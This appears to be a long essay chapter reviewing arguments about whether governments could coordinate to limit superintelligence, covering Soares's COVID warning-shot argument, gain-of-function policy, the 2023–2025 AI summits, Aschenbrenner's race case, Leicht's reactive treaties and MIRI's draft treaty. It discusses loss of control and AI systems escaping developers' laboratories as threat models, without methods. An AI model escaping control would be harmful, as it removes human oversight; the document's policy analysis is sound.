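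Anyone who shared the friend's worry had a reason not to approach governments at all. It is hard to know how many researchers kept quiet for this reason, but the more who did, the weaker governments' inaction before 2022 is as evidence that they would not have listened.

Tomasik was not optimistic about arms control itself. He quoted a 1986 judgement by the arms control specialist Ted Greenwood that no agreement had ever inhibited a technological change that the United States both wanted and could pursue at the time. Greenwood thought the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles was more significant, but it too restricted one application of a known technology and did not stop development. If Greenwood was right, an agreement on superintelligence would have no precedent unless leaders stopped wanting the technology. Tomasik thought the best hope might be a world government with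 a monopoly on military development, but he also advised preparing for arms control among existing states.

### Whether forecasters underrate alarm

Schubert (2016) was more hopeful, and argued in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* that people making predictions tend to underestimate how hard others will work to avoid a disaster. Schubert called this "sleepwalk bias", because such forecasters assume that people will sleepwalk into a catastrophe they can see. Marx, for example, did not expect the ruling classes to make the concessions that would avert a revolution, and forecasters of resource shortages and of the Y2K computer bug made similar mistakes.

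He gave two explanations. The first is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. The second is that forecasters confuse predictions, which are what they would bet on, with warnings, which are what they think will happen if nobody acts. A frightening prediction can be more effective than a conditional warning, but it turns out to be wrong if it prompts enough action.

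Schubert's readers gave examples of the opposite mistake. Europe's diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War and failed. The *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, yet many of its lifeboats left partly empty. Schubert had claimed only that people expect sleepwalking more often than it occurs, but nobody has counted a fair sample of predicted disasters to check. People also easily forget disasters that were avoided, and some, such as nuclear war, may have been avoided more by luck than by effort.

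In response, Schubert listed conditions that make real sleepwalking more likely. The catastrophe may arrive too fast, be hard to observe, or matter less to voters than more immediate concerns. Conflict or free-riding may prevent cooperation, or the problem may prove technically harder than expected. He named AI as a possible example of a hard-to-observe catastrophe, but rivalry between states and the unsolved problem of controlling superintelligence also fit his list, as would a sudden jump in AI's abilities. Sleepwalk bias is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts that leaders will ignore a visible disaster, but it is less reassuring about AI than about most of the cases that inspired the idea.

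Predicting a catastrophe can serve as a warning, since it may frighten people into preventing it. Predicting that governments will never cooperate probably makes cooperation less likely, because people who believe the prediction stop asking governments to cooperate.

### The pandemic as a practice run

COVID-19 came closer to testing the pessimists' view of governments. Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser at MIRI, drew the pessimists' conclusion in October 2022 in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, writing as So8res (2022). Early in 2021, he had urged people in effective altruism, the movement that funds much AI safety work, to do everything they could to make governments sensible about biological risks, as practice for AI.

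Soares suggested banning gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more transmissible or more deadly to study it, as the practice task. He argued that this should be far easier than restricting AI. Governments often fund the laboratories, so they could simply stop paying. Hardly anyone makes money from the work, and he thought its main supporters were a few researchers who found it interesting. AI has enormous commercial backing, and the argument that it will lead to catastrophe is more abstract.

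The warning was also about as strong as a warning can be, since the pandemic had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. Yet Soares thought the campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". There was no global ban or anything as good, and the US government went on funding dangerous experiments while neglecting work that might help. Congress had also dropped $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from President Biden's spending plans. Soares concluded that if a real pandemic couldn't produce agreement on this easy problem, a warning shot from AI wouldn't produce agreement on the much harder problem of AI.

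Soares considered two ways of resisting this conclusion. One was that AI might need only small and imprecise help from governments. Perhaps it would go well by default as long as regulators did not break up a careful company at the wrong moment, or no authoritarian state built it first. Soares admitted that he did not really understand this view and might be describing it badly.

The other was that governments listen to senior advisers, and the people he trusted on biological risk were still young and little known. In twenty years they might be advising ministers. Soares had some sympathy for this but doubted that sensible advisers make much difference. He thought that anyone counting on a warning shot had to explain why such advisers would be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

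The argument has a weakness that Soares did not address. Scientists and governments still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, so it was a clear warning about pandemics but an ambiguous one about gain-of-function research. That makes it a weaker test than a disaster with an agreed cause. But the cause of an AI accident might be equally disputed, with the company blaming its customer and the government blaming hackers, which would make the comparison closer.

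### What the replies add

Several commenters questioned how much could be inferred from one failure. Kokotajlo, the forecaster who later argued for a deal with China, wrote in a comment on Soares's post that a government can be competent at one thing and incompetent at another that is objectively easier. He thought this left some hope, perhaps 10%, that governments would behave sensibly about AI, especially after a warning shot.

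Suppose, using invented numbers, that you are evenly split between thinking governments respond well to 70% of clear warnings and thinking they respond well to 20%. A single failure lowers your confidence in the more optimistic view from 50% to about 27%. A single success of equal relevance then raises it to about 57%. The strength of Soares's evidence therefore depends on whether governments have any comparable successes, and on how comparable they are.

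His critics offered several examples. Engineers and officials repaired computers before the Y2K bug could cause chaos. Under the Nunn-Lugar programme, which began in 1991, the United States paid to secure and dismantle the weapons of the former Soviet Union. Governments also track asteroids that might hit the Earth. One critic suggested that governments are more likely to act when a danger threatens decision-makers personally, strikes at a definite moment, makes a good political story and has a ready response. AI fits the first condition well but most of the others poorly.

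These successes have limited value as evidence about AI because they involved things people had little reason to want or keep, whereas plenty of people want superintelligence. Nobody wanted the Y2K bug or an asteroid strike, and Russia received help for giving up weapons it could no longer easily guard. Another participant recalled that Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher, had studied past bans and concluded that "things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them". Chemical weapons had not proved very effective in modern war, and manufacturers could replace CFCs fairly easily.

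The slow spread of nuclear weapons is a better counterexample. Many states would have liked a bomb, and one commenter argued that stopping them was harder than the ban on gain-of-function research that governments failed to achieve. Another replied that the two superpowers had strong reasons to stop other countries and enough leverage to do it, and that AI is very profitable and more useful than most of the military technologies that states have failed to ban. The first commenter agreed with much of this, but guessed that a clear warning shot would give the United States and China strong reasons to discourage dangerous AI.

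A defender of Soares said that critics had misread his argument. On this reading, Soares thought that AI was a harder problem than any governments had solved, not that governments never do anything right. Relying on them therefore required evidence that outsiders could make a government perform better than any had before. The defender argued that COVID-19 was the best available chance to gather such evidence and had produced none. This is a fair defence, but it depends on already believing that the problem is harder than anything governments have managed. Someone who thinks a useful agreement would be about as hard as non-proliferation doesn't need governments to perform better than they ever have.

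Others doubted that anyone had made the "valiant effort" Soares described. One asked for a list of failed campaigns and didn't get one. A British group formerly called No More Pandemics had campaigned for pandemic preparedness but had paused its operations by the time of the discussion. Someone who had worked on policy in Britain during the pandemic had the opposite experience to Soares, finding influencing policy easy, valuable and neglected, and was disappointed that so few people had tried to do more of it.

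Ian David Moss, who works on improving institutions, thought that Soares expected results too soon. Activists outside effective altruism consider six to ten years normal for a significant reform, with many failures along the way. He pointed to a campaign by the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures that took eight years and $100 million before Congress let Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, negotiate some drug prices. By that standard, it was too early in 2022 to say that pandemic policy had failed. Moss's answer makes governments look more responsive, but eight years may still be too slow for anyone who expects superintelligence within a decade.

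Some AI safety researchers had never counted on governments. Evan Hubinger hoped that a warning shot would change the behaviour of companies already worried about AI, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Rohin Shah expected one to lead to more safety research and make it easier to persuade companies to use the results. Both can accept much of what Soares said about governments, but a company that slows down alone still has to worry about its competitors.

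One person replied that the US government already took AI more seriously than COVID-19 because it saw AI as a matter of national security. Another answered that this was no help if it meant building the dangerous system first to beat China. He added that officials concerned with AI safety mostly meant problems like biased data and racist outputs, not loss of control. If he was right, American leaders in 2022 had heard of AI risk but not of the risk that Soares feared, which supports the view that governments had not yet been fairly tested.

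### What happened to gain-of-function research afterwards

Soares's example looks different now that the US government has moved to restrict risky research on pathogens. In May 2024 the Biden administration published a stricter oversight policy, to take effect a year later. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to start, President Trump signed an executive order that went further. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and paused other federally funded research of this kind until the White House produced a new policy. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal research funding for up to five years.

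"Approximately nothing" therefore no longer fairly describes the American response. Soares said a sensible government could easily stop paying for the experiments, and the order does much of that. It came two and a half years after Soares wrote and more than five years after the pandemic began, which fits Moss's expectation that reforms take years.

The order is weaker evidence against Soares's claim about coordination, because one country restricted its own spending and no treaty bound anyone else. It did not itself ban privately funded research, though it called for a strategy to cover such work, and a later president can revoke the order. The White House science office had 120 days to write the replacement policy and missed the deadline in September 2025. The change was also not mainly a success for the patient advisers in Soares's second counter-argument, because it owed a good deal to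 politicians who believed that a laboratory leak had caused the pandemic. That belief had become much more common on one side of American politics than the other.

The United States had done something similar in October 2014, when it paused new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause followed accidents at federal laboratories and an outcry over experiments that made bird flu spread between ferrets. It was lifted in December 2017. A few frightening accidents had thus led to a pause within months, while a later pandemic took five years to do the same. The size of a warning shot seems to matter less than whether people agree on its cause and whether officials have a simple response ready. That is mildly encouraging about AI, since a small but unmistakable accident might be enough. However, the 2014 pause also shows how easily restrictions lapse once the alarm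 fades.

Soares's evidence has weakened mainly as support for the claim that governments ignore warnings. It still counts against expecting a quick international agreement. Soares later came to support a treaty on superintelligence, although he had argued that a warning shot probably would not produce one.

### An option few had examined

In December 2022, two months after Soares's post, Katja Grace published an essay arguing that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down without thinking it through. She caricatured the field's history as a conversation in which some people say that AI might kill everyone, so they will build a perfectly good, godlike AI to prevent it. After a decade and a half they give up. When others suggest trying to stop the dangerous AI instead, they reply that this would require coordinating a lot of people, and they are not delusional. This fits Yudkowsky's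 reasoning in 2008 fairly well, since he chose the local strategy largely because the political ones looked so hard.

Grace also argued that restraint was more common than her colleagues assumed. Societies have slowed or abandoned many technologies, including human cloning and geoengineering, without a world government forcing them to. Biologists organised their own moratorium on some genetic engineering in the 1970s. American regulators blocked human trials of a vaccine against strep A for decades, although the disease kills hundreds of thousands of people a year. Some of these restrictions were mistakes, but even those are evidence that valuable technologies do not always advance as fast as they can. However, few of these technologies would have given military supremacy to whoever ignored the restriction, so the examples are better evidence of public caution than of how rival great powers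 behave.

Some objections to slowing down applied even if it was possible. Shah had argued that a pause could increase the eventual danger, because chips and algorithms would keep improving in the meantime and AI might then advance in a sudden jump. Limits might also bind the companies that took safety seriously while missing those that dismissed the risk and described their products as ordinary tools. Both problems depend on how an agreement is written. Limiting chips as well as training would leave less room for a jump, and covering every large developer would avoid singling out the careful ones.

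Andrew Critch, who had left MIRI for academia around 2017, agreed with Grace that outsiders were a neglected source of help. He had explained the danger to Uber drivers, academics and people at social events, and they grasped it easily. He wrote that the argument is simple, because things smarter than us can outsmart us and cause us trouble. He had earlier suggested that AI companies could show their systems to influential outsiders, who might then support regulation. The researcher John Wentworth had asked in response how this would ever lead governments to stop dangerous AI when they would not even ban gain-of-function research. Wentworth's reply was popular on LessWrong, and Critch thought the community had spent years underrating everyone outside it. He suspected that this had led it to plan more drastic actions than necessary, such as using a powerful AI to stop everyone else from building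 one.

Critch's conversations are anecdotes, but they count against the claim that the danger is too strange for ordinary people to understand. They are weaker evidence of what people do once they understand it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that hardly anyone doubted outsiders could recognise the risk, and that many who do recognise it respond by going to work on more capable AI. The pandemic had made him less hopeful about coordinating with the rest of the world.

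Another reader pointed out that people are also easily convinced that aliens visit the Earth, and that agreeing with an argument in conversation is different from expecting it to come true. This reader found it strange that US government reports from 2016 and 2017 suggested both that AI might matter as much as mobile phones and that it might end life on Earth. The people who wrote them seemed not to have considered that the second possibility could be real. Many machine learning researchers had said in a survey that their field had a substantial chance of killing everyone, and had kept working in it.

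## 2023 to early 2025: governments take notice, and the fear becomes that they will race

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year governments were publicly discussing the danger of losing control of AI. That undercut the simplest reason for pessimism, that leaders would not notice until it was too late. Many researchers stayed pessimistic, but they now worried that governments would notice how powerful AI was becoming and race each other to build it.

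### What governments signed

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field. The statement was not binding, but ministers could no longer assume that only eccentrics feared extinction from AI.

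The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and listed problems of control among the possible causes. They promised to study the risks together, support a network of researchers and meet again in 2024. Each country remained free to choose its own policies, and none agreed to any limits. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) reports that on the second day ten countries, the EU and the leading Western AI companies, but not China, endorsed joint work on safety testing.

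American and Chinese officials held their first government talks about AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed at a summit in California that such talks were needed. The talks produced no agreement. Afterwards, the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*). According to Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, both sides acknowledged that AI carries risks, and China wanted the United Nations to take the lead in governing it.

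When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary echoed the point. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never said this together before and had not had such an agreement a year earlier. So the two rivals were able to move closer on a question about AI within a year.

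But they had picked an easy question. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing this decision to a machine, and called the statement a basic principle to build on. Neither country gave up anything it wanted, and both could still build AI of any kind. When a reporter asked whether Sullivan had any assurance that Donald Trump, the incoming president, would act on it, he answered, "No, obviously not". That same month, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

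By the Paris summit of February 2025, governments were talking much less about danger. The French hosts had renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and President Macron used it to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, reports that an opening address dismissed existential risk as science fiction and that outside organisations had to hold their presentations on security threats in hotels around the city. RUSI judged that the organisers had "excised" the discussion of risk.

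Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China, signed the final declaration, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Britain refused because it wanted more practical clarity on global governance. The United States also refused, and Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation would deter innovation (DW, 2025). The refusals themselves had little practical effect, because the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covered only civilian AI and would not have limited anyone's models. But the change of mood lasted. That summer the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, issued a statement on AI and prosperity that never used the word "safety", as Kraus (2025) observed in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*.

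Nobody at these meetings proposed halting work on superintelligence, so the meetings are poor evidence that states would reject such a proposal. They are better evidence of how governments' interests shifted. In 2023 governments were willing to endorse a warning about control, but by 2025 they mostly wanted to discuss investment.

### The argument for getting ahead

Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on how to control superintelligence, published his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024 (Kannegieter, 2024). It offered an influential explanation of why informed governments would race. Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would "wake from its slumber" and have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and he thought that it should.

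Aschenbrenner's argument, in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, starts with the Gulf War of 1991. An American-led coalition with equipment some 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's beat the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do decades of military research in a few years, so a lead of one to three years in AI could be just as decisive. It might even let the leading state find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, including those on submarines, in which case the rival's arsenal would no longer protect it.

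He expected China to compete hard once its leaders saw this. China builds power stations much faster than the United States, and he thought American AI companies guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal the algorithms it lacked.

A safety treaty therefore "seems fanciful" to him. Any leaders who take AI seriously enough to fear losing control of it will also have realised that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind for good. He also thinks breakout would be too easy. When the superpowers cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so a cheat who secretly built a few more would have gained little. A ban on superintelligence would be more like a world with no nuclear weapons, where the first country to build a few could threaten everyone else.

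Aschenbrenner says that controlling AI systems much smarter than people is an unsolved but solvable problem, and he wants the United States to have a lead partly so that it has time to be careful. With a two-year lead, a country could spend six months making its systems safer and still be 18 months ahead, but a two-month lead would leave no time to spare. He expects coordination to come on American terms after the most dangerous part of the race, once it is clear that the United States will win. He thinks it should then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for safety rules and limits on who may have superintelligence.

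An American lead could provoke China to attack before the two sides reached any agreement. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, a short version of Katzke and Futerman's argument, points out that if superintelligence confers a decisive military advantage, China would rationally see an American project as a threat to its existence. China has missiles that can hit data centres anywhere in the world. Aschenbrenner partly concedes the point in a footnote, where he expects each side to have a big incentive to disable the other's data centres before it falls irreversibly behind. He hopes that a large enough American lead would persuade China to negotiate instead. But China would have to watch that lead grow for some time before it received an offer, and his own argument implies that it would have strong reason not to wait.

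The size of a country's lead also depends partly on what its rival does. If an American national project prompts a Chinese one, the United States could spend a great deal and still be only two months ahead, with both countries moving faster than before.

Aschenbrenner's predictions about technology have so far held up better than his political ones. Dubach checked them in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* in May 2026 and judged that most of the technical forecasts he examined had come true, had gained support or were on course. But the AI companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had loosened export controls when Aschenbrenner wanted tighter security. This is one blogger's assessment, and some of the deadlines have not yet passed. Still, it counts slightly against the view that a government that notices AI will put everything into a race, unless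 the American government had not properly noticed.

### Awareness of power and awareness of danger

A government can easily become aware of AI's power without becoming aware of its danger. Leaders who are aware of its power expect AI to decide which countries grow rich and which win wars. "Elite awareness" here means awareness of the danger, which is that the people who build AI, including those in the leaders' own country, could lose control of it. Aschenbrenner, however, assumes that governments will become aware of both at about the same time.

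Several researchers who favoured an agreement thought this had happened in Washington. In their experience, officials who had heard of AI risk had mostly heard about misuse, such as terrorists designing a pathogen, and about China. If the danger lies in who has the technology, the natural response is to make sure America gets it first. Getting it first does not help against loss of control, because a superintelligence that escaped from a laboratory in California would be as dangerous to Americans as one that escaped in Beijing.

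The diplomatic record fits this account fairly well. After Geneva, the only specific danger the White House said it had raised was misuse, including by China. The Lima statement was about nuclear weapons. The Bletchley Declaration is the main exception, since its signatories mentioned control. But officials negotiated that wording on behalf of 28 countries, so it is weak evidence of what any president believed.

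The order in which leaders come to believe in AI's power and its danger may also matter. In the invented game earlier, a country that races alone and avoids catastrophe gets 10, and racing alone beats mutual restraint only if the risk of catastrophe is below 3.6%. Suppose advisers convince its leaders that winning is worth 50. The expected payoff from racing alone becomes 50(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 50 − 150*p*. This exceeds the 6 from mutual restraint whenever *p* is below 44/150, about 29%. Leaders who have learned only about AI's power would then need to believe in a risk about eight times as large before they preferred to hold back. A campaigner who gets officials' attention by telling them how powerful AI will be could make it harder to persuade them later that the danger justifies restraint.

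Critics of Aschenbrenner also argued that his plan asks more of governments than the ban they favored. His plan needs officials who understand superintelligence well enough to oversee making it safe, perhaps within weeks, and who can tell when an AI system's advice on the subject is wrong, while a ban needs officials who are frightened enough to refuse permission, which governments do all the time. This is a good point about competence, but it leaves out the years of monitoring and enforcement that a ban would need when other states badly want what it forbids.

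Some doubted that a fuller briefing would change much. People who think the risk is very high have failed to convince many AI researchers who know their arguments well, so inside a government they might become one more faction, much like environmentalists. A government that accepted the danger of superintelligence would still want less capable AI for drones and cyber operations. Nobody can say exactly where such systems end and superintelligence begins, so rival governments might suspect each other of approaching superintelligence under cover of ordinary military work.

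One proposal for reducing that suspicion was for the United States to restrict its own companies first. If a government asks its rival to stop while its own laboratories carry on, the rival may conclude that the warning is a trick. China might believe the warning if the United States restricted its companies first, because doing so would put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not follow. That would partly meet the game's requirement that each side know the other is afraid.

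Others doubted that officials understood AI's power, let alone its danger. In March 2025, when LessWrong readers discussed *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, an interview with Biden's former AI adviser Ben Buchanan, one replied that the government "hasn't a clue". The reader argued that AI companies were openly promising to upend the balance of power, and that anyone who believed them would be trying to nationalise or ban the work, even if they had no fear of the AI itself. This follows only if people act on their beliefs. Machine learning researchers who fear their own field often don't, and officials may also have believed much more than their behaviour suggested.

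Some well-briefed people, such as Aschenbrenner, want to race or at least to lead, which is also a problem for the hope that a better briefing would change the conclusion. The founders of the AI company Anthropic have warned about loss of control for years, yet Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for China to catch up. Anthropic has a commercial interest in American leadership, but its position is coherent for anyone who thinks that careful developers with a lead can keep the risk fairly low. These people differ from supporters of a ban mainly in how likely they think loss of control is and how much they think a lead reduces that risk. Telling a president that the danger exists would not settle either question.

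### Why Leicht expects prevention to fail

Leicht is pessimistic without assuming, as Aschenbrenner does, that superintelligence is a prize worth almost any risk. On 31 March 2025, seven weeks after the Paris summit, he argued in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, that preventive agreements on AI are nearly impossible for reasons any diplomat would recognise. He thinks campaigners treat the problem as one of design, as if a clever enough institution could satisfy everybody's interests, when the countries that matter do not want an agreement.

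The United States wants very little from other countries on AI. If Americans came to dislike how companies were developing or using it, Congress or the states could pass laws without asking anyone abroad. Washington has no AI rules that it wants others to copy. It wants things such as factories, military bases and help with export controls from its allies, but Leicht sees no sign that it wants them to do more about AI itself. He adds that American governments once made concessions to allies in order to lead the free world, but have largely stopped.

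Leicht's argument is convincing about harms that a country can deal with at home, but much less so about loss of control, since no American law can stop a laboratory in China from building a superintelligence that threatens Americans. A president who feared that would want a major concession from Beijing. So Leicht's account of American incentives holds only while American leaders are unaware of the danger, which the people he is arguing with hope to change.

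Verification is a problem even for governments that want a deal. Inspectors might need access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, or to the process that produced them. Governments might want to hide even a model's size or the amount of compute behind it from a rival. China might also have to disclose its chip imports, including smuggled ones. Leicht grants that researchers have made real progress on technical methods of checking, but he doubts that two governments very suspicious of each other would trust them. Countries that agreed on common rules for civilian technology have usually avoided sharing anything that bears on national security, but he expects an AI agreement to be more like disarmament.

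Leicht also does not expect other countries to push Washington and Beijing into an agreement. Britain started the series of safety summits but lost control of it as more countries began to care about AI and stopped accepting the British focus on safety. France then dropped that focus. Leicht thinks that governments in most middle powers know less about AI, and care less about it, than the two governments they would be trying to restrain, so they bring neither leverage nor expertise. Washington and Beijing could also see any proposal from them as an attempt to slow the leaders down and catch up.

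Leicht finds the clearest sign of how differently states value AI in their reactions to the American "diffusion framework". In its final weeks, the Biden administration sorted the world's countries into three tiers and gave only the top tier unlimited access to the best American AI chips. It put India in the second tier and split the European Union's members between tiers. Leicht argues that if those governments had understood what the chips might mean for their security and prosperity, they would have made threats and counter-offers and held emergency meetings. He saw nothing of the kind. Some of them may have expected the next president to scrap the framework, as Trump's administration did in May 2025, but the muted response still suggests that few foreign ministries thought it urgent.

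### When each awakening reopens the bargain

Leicht's most original point is that governments would change their minds about what AI is while they were negotiating a treaty. Even if some treaty would satisfy every government today, negotiating it would take years. Their views might change several times in those years, and each time they would want to reconsider what they had already conceded.

He illustrates this with the EU AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024. It began as a technical law on product safety, and officials from the relevant ministries negotiated compromises that suited such a law. During the negotiations, AI became famous and voters began to pay attention. Governments started to see the Act as economic policy with some bearing on security, so concessions that had made sense for consumer protection no longer did. Ministers and heads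 of government took over from the officials, and they had little reason to respect bargains others had made for other purposes. Leicht says the Act almost failed. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recounts that France and Germany succeeded in weakening its requirements for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT.

But the Act did pass, and despite the French and German lobbying, it included specific rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission's original proposal had lacked. Governments' new attention to AI nearly wrecked the negotiations, but it also widened what they covered. The EU had advantages that a treaty between rivals would lack, such as a parliament, a court and a habit of completing the legislation it starts. Still, the example shows that a sudden change in how governments see AI can reopen a bargain,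 though not whether the new one will be weaker or stronger.

Awakenings can upset a refusal to agree as well as an agreement. A government that rejects limits because it sees AI as an export industry may reconsider when it comes to see AI as a threat. The disruption should also fade once leaders understand AI about as well as they ever will. Leicht replies that anyone who waits for leaders to reach that understanding may wait too long. This is a serious worry with a technology that changes every few months, but a shortage of time does not make agreement impossible at any given moment.

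### Preparing for a crisis instead

Leicht concludes that people who work on international AI policy should mostly stop designing preventive agreements and prepare for reactive ones. He imagines events that might suddenly give governments the same interests. Criminals or terrorists might use AI to create a new pathogen or launch a cyberattack that threatened whole countries. A rogue state might be close to getting superintelligence, much as the world feared Iran would get a nuclear bomb before the 2015 deal. An AI race might become too expensive for the states that were winning it, as the naval race had by 1922. Or AI might cause enough unemployment in poor countries to set off mass migration.

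He expects many such moments, each producing an agreement about one narrow problem. Heads of government would negotiate in a hurry, late at night, with whatever advisers their staff could find. This frightens him somewhat. The leaders who wrote the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War ignored expert advice because voters wanted to punish Germany, and he thinks an AI agreement made in anger could go wrong in the same way.

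To guard against this, he wants experts to write texts in advance and keep them "in the drawer". The texts should be short and use the language of the officials who would apply them, whether those officials work on security or on jobs. They should be modular, so that leaders can accept one part without the rest. A text about AI systems that escape their developers' control might have one page obliging governments to report an escape within a day, another suspending the training of similar systems, and a third letting in inspectors. Two presidents who could not agree on inspectors could still sign the first two pages. Leicht admits that such texts will look incomplete, and that many experts will complain that their own worst fear is missing.

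He also wants someone to brief the middle powers, particularly countries that have often hosted or brokered negotiations, such as Switzerland and Qatar. He has no hope that they will lead, but he still thinks it is worth informing them early, so that they understand what is happening when the crisis comes and can help.

### Whether an agreement has to wait for harm

Leicht expects states to agree to limit AI, but only after crises. Two of his reasons for ruling out earlier agreements, American indifference and differing views of AI's importance, describe the world in the spring of 2025 and could change. The harm from exposing secrets looks like a more lasting obstacle, but a crisis would not remove it either. A crisis would only make governments more willing to accept that harm, and a strong enough fear of something that had not yet happened might do the same.

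The distinction between preventive and reactive agreements is also less clear than it seems. Leicht counts the Iran deal as reactive, although he calls its purpose preventive. Iran had no bomb in 2015, but everyone already knew what a nuclear weapon could do. The Montreal Protocol came before most of the harm that governments feared. In both cases, governments' belief in the danger mattered more than whether they had already suffered from it. For AI, a demonstration that convinced both Washington and Beijing of the danger might lead to an agreement as a disaster would, although nobody knows what such a demonstration would look like.

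Someone who fears loss of control has another reason to be uneasy about Leicht's alternative. None of the four events he describes involves a company losing control of its AI, and in the second, the great powers already have superintelligence and are trying to keep it from others. If the first superintelligence is likely to be uncontrollable, an agreement made then would come too late. His method could still help if a warning shot came first, since experts could draft an agreement for that case now.

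On 30 March 2026, a year after Leicht, Chatham House reached much the same judgement. It too argues that the United States has no reason to accept international limits while it can regulate at home, and that China cannot let outsiders examine its model weights. Its agreement with Leicht is weaker evidence than an independent judgement would be, because several of its reasons closely follow his and it cites him on a related point. It adds that deciding by consensus weakens the UN's agreements, and that governments have fallen far behind companies in expertise. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million for its first two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major private laboratories spend in a week.

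Chatham House is cautiously hopeful about what a crisis could achieve. It finds that past crises have often produced new rules, but not reliably good ones, and that the quality of the rules depends heavily on earlier preparation. It also thinks that countries increasingly cannot agree on basic facts, and that most regulators depend on AI companies for information about what the companies' systems can do. Both problems would make it harder for governments to agree on what had caused an AI accident, the same difficulty that weakened COVID-19 as a warning about gain-of-function research.

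## 2025 to 2026: the argument that coordination has not been tried

Leicht and Chatham House explain the lack of a treaty by what states want. In 2025 and 2026, other researchers and campaigners argued that there was no treaty because hardly anyone had asked for one. In their view, nobody has yet given leaders who understand the danger a serious proposal to limit superintelligence, so governments can't be said to have refused.

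### A treaty for governments that recognise the danger

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and the book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The draft is meant for governments that recognise the dangers of superintelligence and want to stop anyone from building it. The drafters say that they are not policymakers or experts in international law, that most of their numbers are guesses, and that in practice its provisions would probably be split among several treaties.

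In the preamble, the parties declare that they are alarmed that superintelligence would kill everyone. A government that put the risk at 5% might want many of the same rules, but it could hardly agree to that statement.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for that safely, so the draft also bans steps towards it. Any development that breaks the treaty's limits without permission from a new international agency counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. The agency's council would have 15 members, and a simple majority could order an inspection. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have guaranteed seats but no veto, which is close to what Baruch demanded in 1946 and the Soviet Union refused. The drafters expect that some worried states would prefer smaller steps that keep a later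 halt possible. They advise against this because they doubt the situation will become much clearer before it is too late.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI makes the claim about awareness more directly. They expect other countries to sign once those countries "understand AI risks better" and conclude that they need to coordinate. But this prediction is about the countries that would follow the United States and China, and the draft also offers them security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, with sanctions as a last resort. Because the draft assumes that the United States and China are already worried enough to lead, it explains how a coalition could grow better than how one would start.

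Scher and colleagues also want an agreement text ready for when world leaders mobilise. Leicht gives much the same advice. The main difference is that Leicht expects only a crisis to mobilise them.

### Whether the details have to come first

The policy researcher David Manheim argues that countries with a clear shared goal can work out the rules of an AI treaty as they negotiate. He is replying to people who object that nobody knows what such a treaty would say. He adds that many treaties let the parties update technical limits later. In his view, the important questions are whether the danger is shared and whether states could verify and enforce an agreement.

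Manheim thinks a treaty on superintelligence would be more like those on nuclear weapons than the one on pandemics, because those who want it agree on what to stop. In 2021 the members of the World Health Organization agreed that they urgently needed a pandemic treaty, but not on what it should achieve. Some wanted fairer access to vaccines, while others wanted better supply chains or attention to animal health. He thinks the resulting text contains no real commitments. With nuclear weapons, nearly everyone wanted to avoid a war, and governments made a series of partial treaties towards that goal over several decades.

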